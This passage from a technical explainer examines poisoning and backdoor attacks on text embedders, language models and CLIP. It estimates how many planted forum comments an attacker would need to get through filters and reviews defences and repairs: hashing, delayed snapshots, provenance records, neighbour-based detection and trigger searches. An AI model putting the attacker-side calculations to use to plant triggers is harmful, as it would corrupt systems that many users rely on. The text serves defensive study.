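Instruction tuning, which trains a model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the increase and the two largest kept less than 15%. The researchers used only 20 test items for each of three pairs of names, so the two or three points left in the largest model could be chance. When they removed all labels marking the poison as a question and an answer, the largest model's preference rose by 18.2 points after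 pretraining and vanished after instruction tuning.

At the lowest poisoning rate, the effect after pretraining grew with model size. But the larger models also trained on more text, so the largest received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though a larger model may also learn more from each example.

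Together, these results and the estimate of how many comments reach the data suggest that this attack would be demanding. For the largest model, the lowest rate amounts to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,400 comments if each has about 50 tokens. An attacker with a success rate of 0.13% per page would have to try nearly 8 million pages to plant that many. Even then, instruction tuning might remove most or all of the planted preference.

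For embedders, this fading is only a rough guide, because their fine-tuning works directly on the similarities between texts.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested four kinds of poison on about 260 to 310 pages each.

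| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 70.0% for the answers, 6.7% for the trigger |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroyed nearly all the unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the claims written in ordinary prose. A planted opinion often survived, but a backdoor would usually break because it needs both its trigger and the behaviour linked to it. Rewriting text pairs in the same way would presumably disrupt a backdoor that relied on a strange word more than an attempt to shift a topic.

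The test is only indirect evidence about synthetic pairs like those used for Qwen3 Embedding, where a language model writes a new query for a document instead of paraphrasing it. Triggers rarely survived paraphrasing, but a model writing a query might include a trigger because an unusual term helps identify the document.

### Removing duplicates

Developers also remove repeated text, and how much poison this removes depends on which texts they compare. Graf and colleagues included a duplicate-page filter, which had no effect on whether the planted comments survived, presumably because the comments were on pages that otherwise differed.

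A pipeline for text pairs can check for repeated passages as well as repeated pairs. If someone attached one passage to 1,000 different posts, a filter that removes only identical pairs would keep all 1,000 because the queries differ, while a filter that removes repeated passages would leave one. Mohr and colleagues used near-deduplication, which also removes texts that are almost the same. Merrick and colleagues removed repeated documents within each training batch, which stops copies of a passage from serving as wrong answers for one another.

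Duplicates also matter when interpreting experiments. Graf and colleagues had only 40 poisoned texts for each pair of names, so each text would have had to appear about 260 times in the training data to reach 520,000 tokens. In a collection of text pairs, a filter for repeated passages could have removed nearly all of these copies.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection for training language models, made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Removing near-copies across all 96 hardly improved the resulting models, while removing them within each snapshot worked better. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear many times in such a collection, along with any text planted on it. E5 used a single Common Crawl snapshot, so its web pairs could not have accumulated copies this way.

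### The same calculation for a forum pair

The 0.13% figure doesn't apply to embedding models, because their developers extract pairs instead of training on whole pages. A reader's comment under a news article might never become part of a pair. But E5's rules do collect Reddit comments, and the filter scores each comment together with its post instead of with everything else on the page.

For a forum comment under rules like E5's, the calculation would be

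P(included) = P(copied) × P(copy used) × P(paired) × P(not a duplicate) × P(consistent),

where each factor is conditional on the ones before it.

| Factor | Meaning for a Reddit comment | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The comment is still up when an archive collects it | Nobody has published the delay between posting and copying |
| Copy used | A developer trains on that archive | Certain for some past archives, unknown for future ones |
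| Paired | The comment meets the rules on length and votes | A new comment starts with the score E5 required; the share that later falls below it is unknown |
| Not a duplicate | No filter removes it as a copy | Depends on which texts the developer compares |
| Consistent | It ranks in the top two for its post | At most about one in five ordinary Reddit and Common Crawl pairs passed; the share for planted pairs is unknown |

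If planted comments passed the consistency filter as often as ordinary ones and none were lost at the other steps, an attacker would need at least 1,250 comments to get 250 pairs into the data. If moderators deleted nine in ten comments before the archive copied them, the attacker would need at least 12,500. Both figures are far below the 190,000 pages in the calculation for language models, but nobody has tested the assumptions behind them, and the attack would fail with any number of comments if the filter rejected every planted pair.

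The product gives an average, and the outcome of a real campaign could be far from it. Graf and colleagues spread their attempts over many unrelated pages, so an attacker could infer little about the rest from failures on some. Comments planted on one forum are more likely to succeed or fail together. They all fail if no developer uses the archive, and if the filter rejects one pair, it will probably reject others like it. A campaign with an average survival rate of 10% might therefore lose every pair in one collection and keep most of them in another.

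## Defences and how well they have been tested

Developers can defend against planted text when they collect text, assemble it into pairs or inspect the finished dataset, and during or after training. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from images or records of Wikipedia edits, and some defences have only been proposed.

### Protecting the copy

A dataset published as a list of web addresses can include a cryptographic hash of each item. Anyone who downloads the item recomputes the hash and discards the item if the two hashes differ, so the new owner of an expired domain can't substitute another image. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of the ten image datasets they studied, and six of the datasets now have hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they logged.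 Three datasets released after their paper first appeared had no hashes.

The check discards harmless images, because legitimate websites change their files too. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Requiring an exact match would therefore discard 62% of the images still available. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes such as resizing, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a harmful image until its hash matches.

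Developers of text embedding models mostly download stored files, so they usually need only one hash per file rather than one per URL. A hash doesn't help if the text was already poisoned when the maintainers computed it.

Snapshots need other defences, because a harmful edit is on the site when the copying program reaches it. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody could predict when an article would be copied. Editors of English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so the researchers estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, assuming the attacker doesn't restore the edit from new accounts. The remaining 10.5% isn't comparable with the 6.5% of articles they thought an attacker could poison with no defence in place, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and the 89.5% comes from a simple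 average.

They also proposed that Wikimedia wait a day after making the snapshot, then apply any corrections by trusted editors before releasing it. Among past edits, 50% of reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the share of bad edits that survive from a half to a tenth. These percentages leave out edits that nobody undid. They are also averages, and an attacker could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either defence.

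A holding period could also work for forums. An archive could collect comments as they are posted, check them again a week later and drop any that moderators had removed. Random ordering would do little for an archive that collects comments continuously, or for Wikimedia's newer exports if they copy every article as of one moment. Neither defence stops a post that nobody removes. A week's wait would hardly have caught the Zurich team's comments, because the moderators did not know about them for months.

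*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) proposes measuring attacks by how far in advance they start and how long they last. An attacker can easily add more poisoned examples but can't go back and start earlier. With text pairs, a developer might distrust any association that appears in only one month of a forum's history. That would work better against a weekend campaign than against one spread over several months, and it would also penalize legitimate associations involving new products and words.

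### Records and limits at assembly

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI data security in *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance recommends provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for all third-party datasets. Users can check a signature to confirm who supplied a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not to tell whether a stranger's comment inside the file was sincere.

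Each mined pair would therefore need a record of the web address, the account, the dates of writing and copying, and the rule that joined the two halves. At 200 bytes a pair, the records for E5's 270 million pairs would take up 54 gigabytes, which is little for a company that can train an embedder. The records would make it possible to apply limits and to investigate later, but they wouldn't stop an attack. Nobody appears to have tested such records, or any of the three measures below, against planted text pairs.

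A developer could limit how many pairs come from one account or domain. With a limit of ten pairs per account, an attacker would need at least 25 accounts to plant 250 pairs and at least 2,700 to plant 27,000. A group like the Zurich team could manage 25. The limit would also exclude most answers from people who have written thousands, and those answers may be among the best on the site.

Another defence is to require agreement between sources. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, but they leave the details to future work. This rule would work poorly for text pairs, because developers remove exact duplicates and most forum answers exist in only one place. A developer could instead check whether the association between a word and a product appears outside a single forum. But much specialist knowledge appears on only one forum,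 and an attacker could post on several.

Developers can also publish their training pairs, as Nomic AI did, so that outsiders can search them for suspicious patterns. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding a public log, like the one used to monitor website certificates, that would let users verify that they had all received the same dataset. But publishing the pairs could also let attackers see which of theirs had passed the filters.

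### Finding poisoned examples by their neighbours

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for poison in the dataset itself. They first trained CLIP on the suspect data so that the model would learn any backdoor in it. In the model's vector space, images with the trigger lay close together and far from other images. They then compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 examples. If one image in 10,000 has the trigger, such a batch contains only 0.2 triggered images on average, so a triggered image will usually be the only one in its batch and have no close neighbours there.

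One of their scores for an image *q* is

S(q) = (1/k) Σ_o d(q) / d(o),

where the sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbours *o* of *q*, and d(x) is the distance from *x* to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. They set *k* to 16. A score well above 1 means that *q* lies in an emptier region than its neighbours do.

They tested this on 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. With a small patch as the trigger and 0.01% of the data poisoned, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one 99.86% of the time. Removing the 1% of pairs with the highest scores was enough to stop the attack, but only about 230 pairs were poisoned, so at least 99% of the roughly 23,000 pairs removed were clean. For E5, 1% would be 2.7 million pairs.

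Other triggers required removing more data. When the researchers removed 10% of the data and retrained the model, the success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15% for the other two. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but training the first model took about 100 processor-hours, and retraining took about the same.

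The method also found a pattern that nobody seems to have planted. Conceptual Captions contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues used optimization to search for an image pattern that would make a model match any picture with that caption. They found one for their own model and another for a public model trained on a larger version of the dataset. The patterns worked 92% and 99% of the time, respectively, when added to test photographs. These results don't establish that the 798 pictures caused the weakness in either model. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), a study of image–text models, describes natural features in unpoisoned models that behave like backdoors.

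Nobody appears to have tried neighbour-based detection on text pairs. Planted pairs would be rare enough for the method, since a batch of 2,048 from E5's collection would almost never contain two of 250 planted pairs. But the method depends on the first model learning the backdoor, and until then, planted comments written in ordinary prose might not be separated from other texts. The filter might also remove harmless texts by mistake, because a question in Yoruba or about an obscure program may have few neighbours in a mostly English collection.

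Detection was also less reliable with an image transformer than with the older ResNet-50, and E5 is a transformer. In the worst case, where the trigger appeared only on images whose captions already named the target, a poisoned image outscored a clean one just 71% of the time. The attack succeeded only 19% of the time on that network, so there may have been less of a backdoor to detect. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other model on the result, but they don't suggest an equivalent for text.

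### Training that resists planted pairs

Some defences leave the poison in the dataset and change how the model learns. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduces RoCLIP, which sometimes matches an image with the most similar caption in a pool instead of its own. This separates many poisoned images from their planted captions. SafeCLIP, from *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), first trains on images and captions separately, then divides the pairs into a safe set and a risky set. It trains the model to match images with captions only on the safe set, which grows during training.

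Both papers report near-total success for their defences. SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 0%, and that of backdoor attacks from as much as 100% to 0%. Huang and colleagues got much more mixed results when they compared both defences with their own, which removes 10% of the data. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | 10% removed, then retrained |
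|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch only on images already captioned with the target | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Colour filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| One particular picture | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The size of the dataset may explain part of the difference, though Huang and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing well. RoCLIP's developers reduced the overlaid-picture attack's success rate to 0.33% in a test with 90 poisoned pairs among 100,000. Huang and colleagues poisoned nearly the same share, 0.1%, but of a larger dataset, which came to about 2,300 pairs. RoCLIP also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, typically from about 17% to between 12% and 13%.

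After training, CleanCLIP fine-tunes the image and caption networks separately on clean data to break the link between trigger and target. Yao and colleagues report that their text-based attacks remained effective against RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP.

None of these methods transfers directly to E5, which uses one network for both halves of a pair. A developer could imitate SafeCLIP by first training on single texts and then treating badly matched pairs as risky, but this would resemble the consistency filter and, like it, miss poisoned pairs that match well. Imitating RoCLIP would mean replacing an answer with a similar one, and the model might then learn less about what answers a particular question.

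*RAGuard* tests protective training on a text retriever, but against passages planted in the search index rather than poisoned training pairs. In 30% of the training examples, the wrong passage was a poisoned rewrite of the right one. On a medical collection the retriever had not been trained on, with 30% of the passages poisoned, the attack success rate fell only from 0.008 to 0.007. The attack rarely succeeded even without the protective training, so the test provides little evidence of whether the training works against planted passages.

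### Searching a finished embedder

Someone who downloads an embedder usually has only the model and its benchmark scores, and average scores are almost useless for finding a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in one query in a million, a benchmark of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if the benchmark contained it and that search failed completely, the average would fall by only 0.01 points out of 100.

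In the image experiments, too, nobody could have identified the poisoned model from its scores on ordinary images. The CLIP model on which the patch trigger worked every time averaged 21.7% across seven datasets, while the one that Huang and colleagues retrained on cleaned data averaged 22.1%.

A more direct approach is to search for the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) describes a program that adjusts an image pattern until unrelated pictures carrying it all get nearly the same vector. If a small pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The search needs no labels and works with a substitute dataset if the original training data is private.

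Text is harder because a program can't change one word gradually into another. *LMSanitator* (2023) avoids this problem by searching for the vector that a backdoor produces instead of the trigger that activates it. The search requires only about 2,000 clean sentences, and the system can then check for inputs whose vectors are close to the one it found. *Assimilation Matters* instead inserts an artificial word vector at the start of each text and adjusts it until different texts get similar embeddings. Such a search can raise false alarms because of the natural features that the paper describes in unpoisoned models.

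These methods look for a trigger that pulls very different inputs to one place in the embedding space. They might miss a weaker backdoor that moves a query only part of the way there, and an attack that shifts the embeddings of one topic has no trigger to find. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) calls backdoors in an embedding space far harder to detect than those in classifiers. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) describes backdoor research on embedding models as at an early stage.

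A developer could look for single-word triggers by testing every word in the vocabulary. Adding each of 30,000 words to 100 ordinary queries makes 3 million short texts, which a small embedder could process with little compute. Any word that always shifted the queries' embeddings in the same direction would be worth investigating. The same search for two-word triggers would require 90 billion texts. Nobody appears to have published either search for a web-trained embedder.

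Comparing two models might also help. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) translates one face-recognition model's vectors into another's and treats a mismatch as a sign of a backdoor. The comparison works only on inputs that contain the trigger. It might also miss a backdoor that two text embedders share because they were trained on the same public files.

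### A suspicious cluster after release

Suppose a developer trained an embedder by E5's recipe, released it, and then found 400 Reddit pairs in the training data that all contain the same unusual word and praise the same product. The developer would first need to find out where the pairs came from. If the developer had kept a record for each pair, the records might show that 40 accounts posted all of them within two weeks, and the developer could look up everything else those accounts wrote. Without records, the developer could only search for similar text, and the original comments might no longer be online. Even complete records might not show why the accounts posted the pairs, because a product's fans may share an odd word, and the birthday cakes also formed a cluster.

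The developer would then check whether the pairs had changed the model by adding the word to several hundred new queries and measuring how far the product's passages rise in the results. For comparison, the developer would repeat the test with other rare words and with another embedder trained without these pairs. If the word has no special effect, the developer can delete the pairs and keep the model.

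Deleting the poisoned pairs from the developer's own files is easy, but other teams may have copied the dataset, and deletion doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Going back to an earlier saved version of the model wouldn't help either. With E5's settings, one of the 400 poisoned pairs would have come up about every 21 training steps, so almost every useful saved version would already have been trained on some of them.

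The surest remedy is to retrain from BERT on the cleaned data and repeat the fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues warn that poisoned pretraining data may require retraining a language model from scratch. Retraining would cost far less for an embedder with 110 million parameters than for a large language model, but users would bear much of the cost. Vectors from the old and new models aren't comparable, so every company using the embedder would have to re-embed its whole collection and rebuild its index.

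Removing the effect of the poisoned pairs from the trained model would take less compute than retraining it. *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) does this for image–text models. It deliberately strengthens the backdoor to identify which suspect pairs matter most, then makes the model unlearn that small group. The developer could also fine-tune the embedder on queries that contain the trigger word, paired with correct passages. Similar training nearly erased Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, but nobody appears to have tested either repair on a text embedder poisoned through web pairs. Both would also change the vectors of other texts, so users might still have to rebuild their indexes.

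In the meantime, a company that runs the embedder as an online service could remove the word from queries before embedding them. This takes effect immediately and doesn't change the index, but it fails if the model also reacts to related words the developer hasn't found. People who downloaded the model would have to filter queries themselves, as would anyone using a version that someone else fine-tuned, and they may not know which model it came from.
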